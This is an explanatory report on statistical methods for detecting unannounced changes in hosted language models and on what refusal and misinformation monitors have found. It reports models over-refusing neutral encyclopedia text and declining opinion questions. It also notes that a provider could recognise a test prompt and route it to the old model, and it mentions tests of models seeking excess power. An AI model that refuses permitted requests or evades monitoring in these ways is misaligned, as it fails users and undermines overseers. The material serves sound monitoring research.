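A model asked to pick a number or a colour at random picks some more often than others, and this pattern differs between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* to check relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. They asked five such questions 50 times each and compared the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. For each question, a chi-squared test adds up the squared differences between the observed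 and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The method then combines the five p-values so that one very small value can dominate the result, which means it can detect a change that affects only one question.

The team tested every pairing of 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models it examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time. A check of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, or roughly $1 to $18 a year if repeated daily. These results are for replacing one model with another, which is much easier to detect than a small edit. The approach suits the forced choices in the election panel, such as *Hamlet* or *Macbeth*, because an observer can apply the chi-squared test directly to the shares of each choice and of refusals.

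### Stability Monitor

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, which checks an endpoint every few hours. Each check sends 800 requests from a fixed set of prompts and turns the short replies into embeddings. If X and X′ are old replies and Y and Y′ are new ones, the energy distance for a prompt is

2 × average ‖X − Y‖ − average ‖X − X′‖ − average ‖Y − Y′‖

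The distance measure is about zero when old and new replies differ from each other about as much as replies from the same date do. The software adds up the distances for all prompts, runs a permutation test, and combines the evidence from successive checks. When the combined evidence passes a threshold, the software records a change and starts again with the newest replies as its baseline.

The researchers tested the system on a model they ran themselves. It detected changes in model family, version, inference software and quantisation at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

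The system also compared providers of the open model Kimi K2 in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes, while DeepInfra's triggered an alarm at nearly every check. DeepInfra is unlikely to have updated the model every few hours. It may have been sending requests to a changing mix of machines, in which case the alarms reflect constant variation rather than a single event.

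### Word counts and sentiment

Other tests measure features a reader can understand. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured word count, sentiment, vocabulary and other features. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare each feature between old and new texts. For every value, such as 100 words, the test finds the share of each set of texts at or below it. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

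Word count was among the best features for detecting a change. With 11,000 texts in each set, it nearly always revealed a difference when one set contained 3 percentage points more text from a second model, but never when it contained 2 points more. The election panel's 350 answers a day are far fewer than that. Larger changes need fewer texts. Word counts from a handful of answers would have shown that Google had replaced its election summaries with links.

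The team also added a hidden instruction to the system prompt of a Llama model that was writing book reviews. One version called the model "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" and another "the brightest and happiest", and both told it to ignore the description. With 3,000 reviews in each set, the test detected both instructions easily. But average sentiment fell in both cases, from 0.58 to 0.42 and 0.48, so the direction of the shift did not show which instruction had been added.

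### False alarms under constant monitoring

At a threshold of 0.05, about one test in 20 gives a false alarm when the model has not changed. The election panel has 17 daily questions and three weekly ones, so each service gets 122 tests a week and about six false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.0004. This cuts the expected false alarms to one every 20 weeks, but the tests miss more of the smaller changes. Repeating each question more times would catch some of these changes but cost more.

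Factories developed control charts to detect changes in their processes. These charts plot a measurement over time and mark limits around its normal level. According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a chart with limits three standard deviations from the average gives a false alarm once every 370 observations on average. With hourly checks on 189 endpoints, that would be about 12 false alarms a day, which helps explain why Chauvin's team required 12 standard deviations.

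A chart of this kind judges each observation separately, so it is slow to notice small, lasting shifts. The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds them up. If z_t is the distance of today's value above its normal level, in standard deviations, then

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − k)

and the alarm sounds when C_t exceeds a limit h. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting it to half the size of the shift the observer wants to detect.

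Suppose a chatbot normally refuses a question 4 times out of 20, with a standard deviation of 1.79, and that refusals then become more common. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, an invented week might look like this:

| Day | Refusals out of 20 | z | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 1.12 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.68 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.12 | 2.47 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.24 | 4.21 |

CUSUM raises an alarm on day 5, whereas a three-sigma chart would have needed ten refusals in one day to do so. Raising the alarm threshold, h, reduces false alarms but delays real ones. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes this type of alarm for refusals and other behaviour, and warns that the observations may depend on one another. This can happen, for example, when a service stores replies and reuses them.

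Stability Monitor uses e-values, which let an observer check the evidence as often as they like. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the assumption that nothing has changed, in a game that is fair if the assumption is true. Suppose the normal refusal rate is 20 percent and the gambler, starting with $1, bets that it has risen to 50 percent. Each refusal multiplies the money by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each answer multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the rate is still 20 percent, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. Four refusals in a row would turn the $1 into about $39.

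The alarm sounds when the money reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm, so the limit for a 5 percent risk is $20. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) explains that this rule keeps the risk at or below α however long the monitoring lasts. If an observer tracks 20 questions and wants a 5 percent risk across all of them, the limit for each question rises to $400. The guarantee depends on a correct normal rate, and an unlucky baseline week could make every later week look unusual.

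### What the tests can miss

These alarms don't identify the cause of a change. A hardware failure triggered one at Parasail, and on one Chutes endpoint the spelling of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The alarms also don't show that a change matters to users. A single step of fine-tuning can set off logprob tracking without altering any answer that a voter would read. Only comparing what the answers say can show whether the change matters.

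For political monitoring, missing a real change is more serious than raising a false alarm. A filter that blocks questions about the 2020 election doesn't affect the prompt "x", so logprob tracking with that prompt would show no change. In three incidents in 2025, Grok users on X got a model with an altered system prompt. A monitor of xAI's API would probably have missed these changes because API requests don't use the app's system prompt.

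Changes that affect only some requests are also hard to catch. Cai's team found that when a fifth of the answers came from a quantised model, model equality testing flagged a change about as often as it would for an unchanged model. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic caused such a partial change, degrading up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and took weeks to discover.

Providers can also make monitoring harder. Anthropic's API returned no log probabilities in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there. It did not add this requirement to its own API. A provider could also recognise the prompt "x" as a test and send it to the old model.

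Some methods can't be used on chat apps, and the rest take longer. The table assumes 50 questions an hour, the rate at which Wang's team collected answers from apps.

| Method | Requests per check | Time needed in a chat app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logprob tracking | 24 in the field study | Impossible without log probabilities |
| B3IT | 15 | Impossible without control of the temperature |
| Model equality testing | 250 | 5 hours |
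| Forced choices | 250 | 5 hours |
| Stability Monitor | 800 | 16 hours |
| Word counts and sentiment | 3,000 or more | 60 hours or more |

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap test to trigger a closer investigation. An election monitor could run the test hourly where the API allows and send the whole panel as soon as the test raises an alarm. The monitor should still send the panel every day, because a new rule about elections may never change the cheap test's results.

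## Comparing what the old and new answers say

After a statistical test raises an alarm, an observer still has to work out what changed in the answers. Suppose a monitor collects 140 answers to question 5 of the election panel, "Did fraud change the outcome in 2020?", in an old wave and 140 in a new one. The answers and counts below for this question are invented.

### Why a word-level diff fails

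Three of the answers are:

- **Old answer A:** No. Courts rejected the lawsuits, and state audits confirmed the result.
- **Old answer B:** Fraud did not change the outcome. Audits by the states upheld the count, and judges dismissed the legal challenges.
- **New answer C:** No. Courts rejected the lawsuits, but questions remain about the result.

A and B make the same claims and come from the same model on the same day, but a word-level diff marks 24 of their 30 words. Such a diff marks every word outside the longest sequence of words that the two texts share. It marks only 8 of the 22 words in A and C, although C leaves out the audits and adds a doubt.

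Even at temperature zero, an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. In a test by the AI company Thinking Machines, described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a model answered one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts.

### Embedding distance

Embeddings handle rewording better. Suppose the average distance between embeddings is 0.10 for two old answers, 0.14 for two new answers, and 0.16 for an old and a new answer. The energy distance, which Stability Monitor uses, is then 2 × 0.16 − 0.10 − 0.14 = 0.08. A permutation test shows whether chance could produce a distance this large.

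The observer can't tell from this number what changed. Refusals lie far from ordinary answers, so a few extra refusals can shift the average as much as a slight doubt added to every answer. Embeddings can also miss a reversal in meaning. "State audits confirmed the result" and "state audits did not confirm the result" share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings are often close together. Embedding distance is most useful for choosing which answers to read.

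### Coded outcomes

Coding means sorting every answer into one of a few categories by written rules.

| Outcome | Rule | Old wave | New wave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered | Takes a position on whether fraud changed the outcome | 126 | 98 |
| Hedged | Discusses the question but takes no position | 7 | 21 |
| Refused | Declines to discuss the question | 7 | 21 |

Refusals rose from 5 percent to 15 percent. A permutation test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so chance is a poor explanation.

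The rules need examples of borderline cases, written before anyone reads the new answers. New answer C counts as answered because it begins with "No". A reply that only sends the user to an official website could count as a hedge or a refusal, and a monitor that switched between the two would report a change even if the model's replies had stayed the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether models seek more power than they need. The test sorted replies by whether they sought the power, declined it or hedged, and counted only declining as good behaviour. An election monitor should report hedges separately, because a hedged answer may still give a voter some information. If the monitor counted hedges as refusals, the refusal rate here would rise from 10 to 30 percent.

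Coding hides everything that happens inside a category. Answers A and C get the same code.

### Correctness and stance

The dated answer key for this question has a single entry, since the right answer is "no" on any date. Suppose 125 of the 126 old answers that took a position were correct, and 97 of the 98 new ones. Accuracy among answers that took a position is then 99 percent in both waves, but the share of all requests that got a correct answer falls from 89 percent to 69 percent. A monitor needs both numbers to detect that wrong answers are still rare but fewer people get correct ones.

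A stance scale measures which side an answer favours and how strongly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 as balanced. For each topic, a model first wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and the judge model compared every new answer with these two examples. Using the same two examples in every wave helps keep the scores comparable over time.

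The midpoint makes sense for a question such as whether to require photo ID, but not for question 5, where an answer halfway between a true statement and a false one is partly false. The scale for question 5 could instead run from 1 (firmly rejects the claim that fraud changed the outcome) to 5 (firmly asserts it), with 1 as the correct answer. If a hedge scores 3 and a "no" with doubts scores 2, the average rises from 1.1 to 1.7.

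Refusals can't be scored on a stance scale, so the average score can stay level while the model stops answering. A model that answers every political question cautiously can also look perfectly balanced. Phan's team therefore scored helpfulness separately, from 0 for refusals and extreme hedging to 5 for direct, thoughtful help. The team also asked matching questions about opposing subjects. GPT-5.5 wrote a strong critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam in the same way, a difference that is hard to see in either answer alone. A monitor can ask both questions in such a pair in every wave and track the difference between the answers.

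### Claim-by-claim diffs

A claim-by-claim diff lists the assertions that appeared, vanished or became more or less common. It takes five steps:

1. Mix the answers from both waves and hide their dates.
2. Break each answer into short assertions that could be true or false on their own.
3. Merge assertions that mean the same, such as "courts rejected the lawsuits" and "judges dismissed the legal challenges".
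4. Record whether each answer asserts, denies or omits each claim.
5. Restore the dates and compare the frequencies.

The table leaves out refusals, which would otherwise make every claim look rarer in the new wave.

| Claim asserted | Old wave (133 answers) | New wave (119 answers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud did not change the outcome | 125 (94%) | 97 (82%) |
| Courts rejected the lawsuits | 112 (84%) | 90 (76%) |
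| State audits confirmed the result | 105 (79%) | 35 (29%) |
| Questions remain about the result | 0 (0%) | 56 (47%) |

Most new answers no longer mention the audits, and nearly half add a doubt that no old answer contained. Mentions of the courts fell less, and that drop could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). A reporter could publish this table with links to all 280 captures so that readers could check each row.

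Merging similar claims is the step most likely to go wrong. An observer who treats "There was no widespread fraud" and "no fraud changed the outcome" as the same claim will miss a shift from one to the other. Long answers contain many claims, and if an observer tests 200 of them at the 5 percent level, about ten will seem to have changed even if none has. One solution is to use half the answers to find the claims that seem to have changed and the other half to test them.

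### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The results of such a comparison depend heavily on the questions and the scoring rules, as the best-known example shows. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared OpenAI's dated March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the paper, from July 2023, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 percent to 86.8 percent. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called the GPT-4 result "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

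All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always said "prime" would have scored 100 percent. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. According to AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed composite. They objected that the original test had measured this change in guessing and gave no evidence of lost ability.

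Chen's team revised the paper in October 2023, adding 500 composite numbers to balance the test. GPT-4's accuracy on the new test fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June. The June result fits the critics' account, since always answering "composite" would score 50 percent. The March result fits less well because, if the scores on primes stayed the same, the March version was right about roughly 70 percent of the composites, too many for a model that nearly always says "prime". The difference may arise because the critics had excluded numbers with factors below 30, which removes easy cases such as even numbers.

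The June version had also largely stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it. In the first test, GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to 4. The critics confirmed this change, but noted that the March version often listed the possible divisors without dividing by them. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still saw no evidence of lost capability and said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring the capability out. The change in behaviour was real, since developers who kept the old prompt got worse answers, but the test doesn't measure what GPT-4 could have done with a better prompt.

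The revision also reversed the result for programming. The first version reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests as delivered fell from 52 percent to 10 percent. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, the share rose from 52 percent to 70 percent, so the code itself had improved.

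The prime-number and programming results are still cited. Price (2024), in *Journal Article*, noted in March 2024 that the paper had appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. In August 2026, Metaxa and Engler cited a 2024 analysis of ChatGPT, apparently this one, for "substantial performance deterioration" in code generation and mathematics. The code did get worse if it has to run exactly as delivered, but its correctness did not deteriorate.

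The findings on opinions have held up better. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of them in March but only 22.1 percent in June. Asked whether the United States would become less important in the world, the June version replied, "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". GPT-3.5 still answered nearly everything, but 27 percent of its choices changed between March and June. When the researchers ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, only 2.8 percent of choices differed for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version, so random variation can't explain most of the change.

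The study also compared individual answers. GPT-4's score on a medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. The new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones, and these largely cancelled out in the average score.

### How a judge model can create a false change

Chen's team labelled the answers to 100 sensitive questions by hand. A monitor that collects 350 answers a day from each service will need a judge model for most of the labelling. The judge receives the question, the answer and the coding rules, and returns a label. The observer should hide the date and the name of the service from the judge.

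Kaplan tested a judge of this kind on 60 replies. An AI assistant also labelled all 60, and Kaplan labelled 20. The judge's labels matched theirs on 96 percent of the replies that took a clear position, but were unreliable on replies based on a misreading of the question. When the judge labelled 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time. It accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons, and most of the rest came from the randomness of the tested models. For a monitor with similar results, adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

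Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a comparison if they stay the same. This is nearly right, but constant biases can still make a real difference look smaller. Suppose a judge recognises 80 percent of refusals and wrongly labels 2 percent of other answers as refusals. A true refusal rate of 5 percent will appear as 0.80 × 5 + 0.02 × 95 = 5.9 percent, and a true rate of 15 percent will appear as 13.7 percent. The measured rise is 7.8 points instead of 10, but there would be no measured rise if the true rate had stayed the same.

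If the judge changes between waves, the monitor can report a change in the chatbot that didn't happen. Suppose the true refusal rate stays at 5 percent, but an update makes the judge label 12 percent of ordinary answers as refusals. The measured rate rises from 5.9 to 15.4 percent.

This happened to researchers who used the Perspective API, a hosted tool that scores how toxic a text is. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 99,000 prompts that the tool had first scored before September 2020. The number rated as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the prompts were unchanged. The team also rescored the stored output of 37 language models in a public ranking called HELM. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, where 1st place is the least toxic.

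In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) used old and new versions of three downloadable models as judges to score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral model gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, but still wrote a specific justification for each. It still distinguished good from bad in code reviews, so a judge that passes a test on one kind of text may fail on another.

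### Detecting and correcting judge drift

The simplest protection is a judge with open weights that the observer downloads and runs. The observer should save the weights, prompt, settings and software version, and change none of them during a series. Even a fixed judge can agree less with human standards as the cases it evaluates change, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. For example, if a chatbot starts to refuse by changing the subject, the judge may label those replies as answers.

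An observer can check a judge throughout a series by using anchor items, which are stored answers that people have labelled and that the current judge labels again at regular intervals. A change in the chatbot can't affect stored answers, so if the judge's labels on the anchors shift, the cause must be the judge or the software that runs it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes an alarm built on this principle using e-values, which allow constant checking. The alarm detected a switch from one Gemini judge to another in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level, repeated after every new observation, gave a false alarm in 75 percent of the runs in which nothing had changed.

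When Li's anchors and main scores trigger alarms at about the same time, the method attributes them to the judge. The chatbot may have changed too, so the observer still has to relabel the chatbot's answers with a working judge.

Zhang and Yang recommend adjusting the scores if the new judge is only stricter or more lenient, rescoring the answers if it ranks them differently, and not using the judge if it gives nearly everything the same score. They found that about 200 calls on anchor items were enough to tell these problems apart. For an election monitor, the anchors should be real answers to political questions, including hedges and refusals.

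The safest response to a new judge is to rescore all the raw answers in the archive. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers rescore a control set each time they add a model, and rescore everything if the control set's results change. The election panel produces about 128,000 answers a year from each service. At the prices in Li's paper, relabelling them would cost about $25 with a cheap judge or $200 with a strong one. The observer should publish the old and new labels together so readers can see which earlier findings depended on the old judge.

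Using judges from different companies provides another check. If only one judge's labels show a rise in refusals, the observer should check that judge first. In a long study, using a judge from the company that runs the chatbot is risky because one update could affect both the judge and the chatbot. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT used an OpenAI model as one of its two judges, but the risk was smaller because the study lasted only four days.

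Agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it seems because judges tend to make the same mistakes, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. On one difficult test, a small Qwen model was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote and 48.2 percent with a majority of five. Mixing models from different companies also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Human labels are still necessary for a sample of answers.

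### How many answers a wave needs

Suppose a monitor wants to detect a rise in refusals from 5 to 15 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, the number of answers needed in each wave is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z_α is 1.96 for the 5 percent risk and z_β is 0.84 for the 80 percent power, both from the normal distribution. The result is 2.80² × 0.175 / 0.01 = 137, and a slightly different standard formula gives 140. The election panel asks each daily question 20 times a day, so it collects 140 answers per question in a week. Detecting a smaller change would take far more answers, about 430 per wave for a rise from 5 to 10 percent.

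The number of false alarms also grows with the number of topics. AI Watchman covers 421 topics, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Testing each topic at the 5 percent level would produce about 21 false alarms per wave (421 × 0.05) even if nothing had changed. If five topics had changed, the monitor would detect about four of them, and they would be hard to distinguish from the false alarms.

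With the Bonferroni correction, the threshold for each topic falls to 0.05/421, or about 0.00012, and z_α rises to 3.85. Each topic then needs about 390 answers per wave, or about 164,000 for all 421. At the average cost in the 2024 election study, this would be roughly $340 a wave.

Zhang and Yang used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The observer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.05/421. That topic and all those before it count as changed. This procedure suits an observer who will read the answers behind every alarm anyway, but a newsroom about to accuse a company over a single topic should use the stricter correction.

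### Repeats and new questions

Asking question 5 another 140 times can show whether the answers to question 5 changed. It can't show whether the service has become more reluctant to discuss elections, because other election questions may behave differently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. If a monitor asks n questions K times each, the variance of the average score is

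(V_q + V_a / K) / n

where V_q is the variation between questions and V_a is the variation between answers to the same question. Repeats reduce only V_a / K, while new questions reduce the whole expression. In Miller's example, V_q is 1/12 and V_a is 1/6. Asking everything twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

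Asking the same questions in both waves helps because some questions always bring more refusals than others, and comparing each question with itself cancels out this difference. In another of Miller's examples, a comparison on 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 percentage points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, asking 1,980 different questions once each, instead of 198 questions ten times each, would lower this to 4.2 points.

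Paraphrases and translations don't count as new questions, because the answers to them tend to change together. Kaplan's test used six paraphrases of most questions, but each group counted as one unit in the statistics. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the margin of error. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations, and warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

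The election panel has only 16 questions. Repeating each one 20 times a day makes it possible to track its answers closely, but so few questions support only tentative conclusions about a service's election answers in general.

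## What repeated monitoring of political and factual answers has found

Several groups now repeatedly ask hosted models political or factual questions, but few keep the questions, models and scoring the same from one round to the next. AI Watchman, which covers 421 topics, comes closest to doing so. It tracks refusals rather than wrong answers.

### How AI Watchman works

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* used 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. The team matched these topics with 3,121 Wikipedia pages, up to ten per topic. They fixed the version of every page so that later edits could not affect the results, and used a translation service to translate each one into Chinese.

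Each prompt is "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a page. If the model declines to copy the text, the software counts a refusal. The team sent these prompts to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek through their APIs. It also sent the page text alone to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that labels text as violent, sexual or otherwise harmful. In summer 2025, the team queried the endpoint every week and the chat models every two weeks, because one round of chat queries took about ten days.

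Encyclopedia pages suit this purpose because their tone is neutral and a model has little reason to refuse to reproduce them. But few users ask a chatbot to do this, and a model that won't copy a page on medical abortion may still answer a question about it, so the results don't show how often ordinary users get refusals. The app may also be stricter than the API. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) tested sensitive statements on ChatGPT and Gemini and found that both moderated content more strictly in the app.

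### Refusal rates by model

| System | Average refusal rate | Rate on topics sensitive in China | Pages both answered and refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |

DeepSeek's refusals on topics sensitive in China are the project's firmest result. They hardly varied over time, with DeepSeek refusing between 94 and 98 of 3,774 prompts in each of the five complete English waves. (A wave has more prompts than there are pages, apparently because some pages belong to several topics.) This result is a difference between companies, not evidence about drift.

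DeepSeek's data also show how an incomplete wave can create a false change. On 29 August 2025, its refusal rate in English seemed to jump from 2.5 to 4.7 percent, but that wave had only 1,480 prompts, of which DeepSeek refused 69. Only seven pages ever switched between an answer and a refusal, so the wave must have included an unusually large share of the pages that DeepSeek always refuses.

GPT-4.1 refused about three times as often as GPT-5, which the team took to confirm OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. Nearly all of the gap comes from refusals that cited the length of the text. Even after the team shortened long pages to 19,000 characters and tried again, 69.8 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length, compared with 5.2 percent of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1.1 percent for GPT-5. Length may not be the real reason for the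 refusals, since GPT-4.1 rejected a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long to repeat but repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

The software also misses replies that don't refuse but still fail to do what the prompt asked. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat a page about Taiwan in English, Chinese, Spanish and French. In April, it replied to the English prompt with different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman would record such a switch as a fall in refusals. GPT-5 sometimes agrees to repeat a page and then stops partway through, and these replies don't count as refusals either.

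### The rise on Israel

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20 to 60 percent. The team suggested that OpenAI might have been responding to pressure over the conflict in Gaza. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise.

AI Watchman sent each page only once per wave. If the topic has ten pages, GPT-4.1 refused two of them in the first wave and six in the last. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.17, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

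That test ignores that both waves used the same pages. Comparing each page with itself gives a slightly stronger result at best. If GPT-4.1 refused the same two pages both times and four more in September, the four changes in the same direction have a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Neither figure accounts for the other 420 topics, any of which could have shown a striking rise by chance. Under the Bonferroni correction, a topic with ten pages would have to go from no refusals to ten, because a rise from zero to nine would narrowly miss the threshold. With one answer per page, AI Watchman could hardly have confirmed a change on any single topic.

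The baseline figure of 20 percent may also come from fewer than ten pages, because the wave of 18 August contained only 2,650 of the 3,774 prompts. If the Israel pages followed GPT-4.1's general pattern, most of the added refusals cited length rather than content. A real change is still possible, but these data provide little evidence for one.

### The rise on abortion

On 2 September 2025, GPT-5 refused requests involving two pages in the abortion category, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". It cited "potentially dangerous procedural details" and "detailed medical instructions or dosages". Texas legislators were debating a bill against abortion medication that week. The rise from zero to two refusals out of ten has a p-value of 0.47, so it could easily be due to chance.

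In the week of 8 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate in the same category reached 30 percent. The team then sent four pages 100 times each.

| Page | Result in the ordinary waves | Refusals in 100 reruns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused in September | 88, and 12 replies that avoided the task |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
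| Skilled worker (control) | Not refused | 0 |

The reruns appear to have used GPT-4.1, so they don't test the rise in GPT-5. By the time of the reruns, GPT-4.1 refused the "Abortion" page nearly every time, so its earlier refusal was not due to chance. The results for the control page show that the model had not begun to refuse everything.

But nobody had sent the same pages 100 times in August, so the reruns can't show how much the refusal rate rose. For example, GPT-4.1 refused the page on anti-abortion movements in three-quarters of the reruns, although it had never refused it in an ordinary wave. Either the model had changed or the single answers in earlier waves had been misleading.

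The earlier waves provide a weak baseline. If GPT-4.1 had always refused "Abortion" 88 percent of the time, the probability of no explicit refusal in two earlier waves would be 0.12², or 1.4 percent, which favours a real change. However, the team chose this page because its result had changed, and among 3,121 pages a few will show such a pattern by luck. The account of the reruns also doesn't give the reasons for the refusals, so some may have been about length. The team's conclusion that refusals on abortion "did likely increase" is reasonable for GPT-4.1 but has much less support for GPT-5.

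A proper baseline would have cost little. A full wave cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, or roughly 1.5 cents and 4 to 6 cents per prompt. At those rates, sending ten abortion pages 100 times each would cost about $15 for GPT-4.1 and $40 to $56 for GPT-5. The team warns that repeating every prompt could multiply its costs a hundredfold, but a monitor can choose a few sensitive topics in advance and repeat only those.

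### What later waves added

Metaxa, who helped build AI Watchman, revisited both findings with Engler in August 2026. They write that GPT-5's refusals on abortion returned to their baseline after a week. They now say that GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel "may have" increased substantially, whereas the 2025 paper stated the increase as a fact.

The return to baseline makes chance a more plausible explanation for the GPT-5 result, since the model could refuse on two borderline pages in one wave and answer in the next. OpenAI could also have tightened a rule and then relaxed it. Either way, the rise was too short to count as drift. Running each page 20 times would have given the team 200 answers on abortion in each wave, probably enough to tell a brief change from noise.

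Some accounts of the project overstate what its data show. Penn Mediated's *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer from the research centre that Engler directs, states that monitoring "has demonstrated" that companies make unannounced moderation choices on political topics. AI Watchman recorded different replies on different dates, but it could not establish that anyone at OpenAI had made such a choice.

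### NewsGuard's false-claim monitor

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading in the news. Its rounds were monthly at first and are now quarterly. Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims* gives the combined results for August 2024 and August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives the figure for January 2026.

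| Round | Chatbots | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% |
| January 2026 | 11 | More than 28% | Not stated |

The rise from 18 to 35 percent in replies repeating a false claim is less alarming than it looks, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among the replies that did answer, the share repeating a false claim rose from 26 percent (18 out of 69) to 35 percent, which is a real deterioration but far from a doubling. If all the remaining replies corrected the false claim, the share of correct replies also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. In the year between the two rounds, AI companies had updated their chatbots to answer more prompts and given them access to the web, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

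The monitor cannot measure drift, because NewsGuard uses new claims as they appear in the news. Chatbots find it harder to recognise a claim as false if few people have published corrections, so a month with difficult claims could raise the error rate even if the chatbots haven't changed. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard says that repeating an audit weeks or months later will probably produce different outputs because of new reporting, differences between users and updates to the models.

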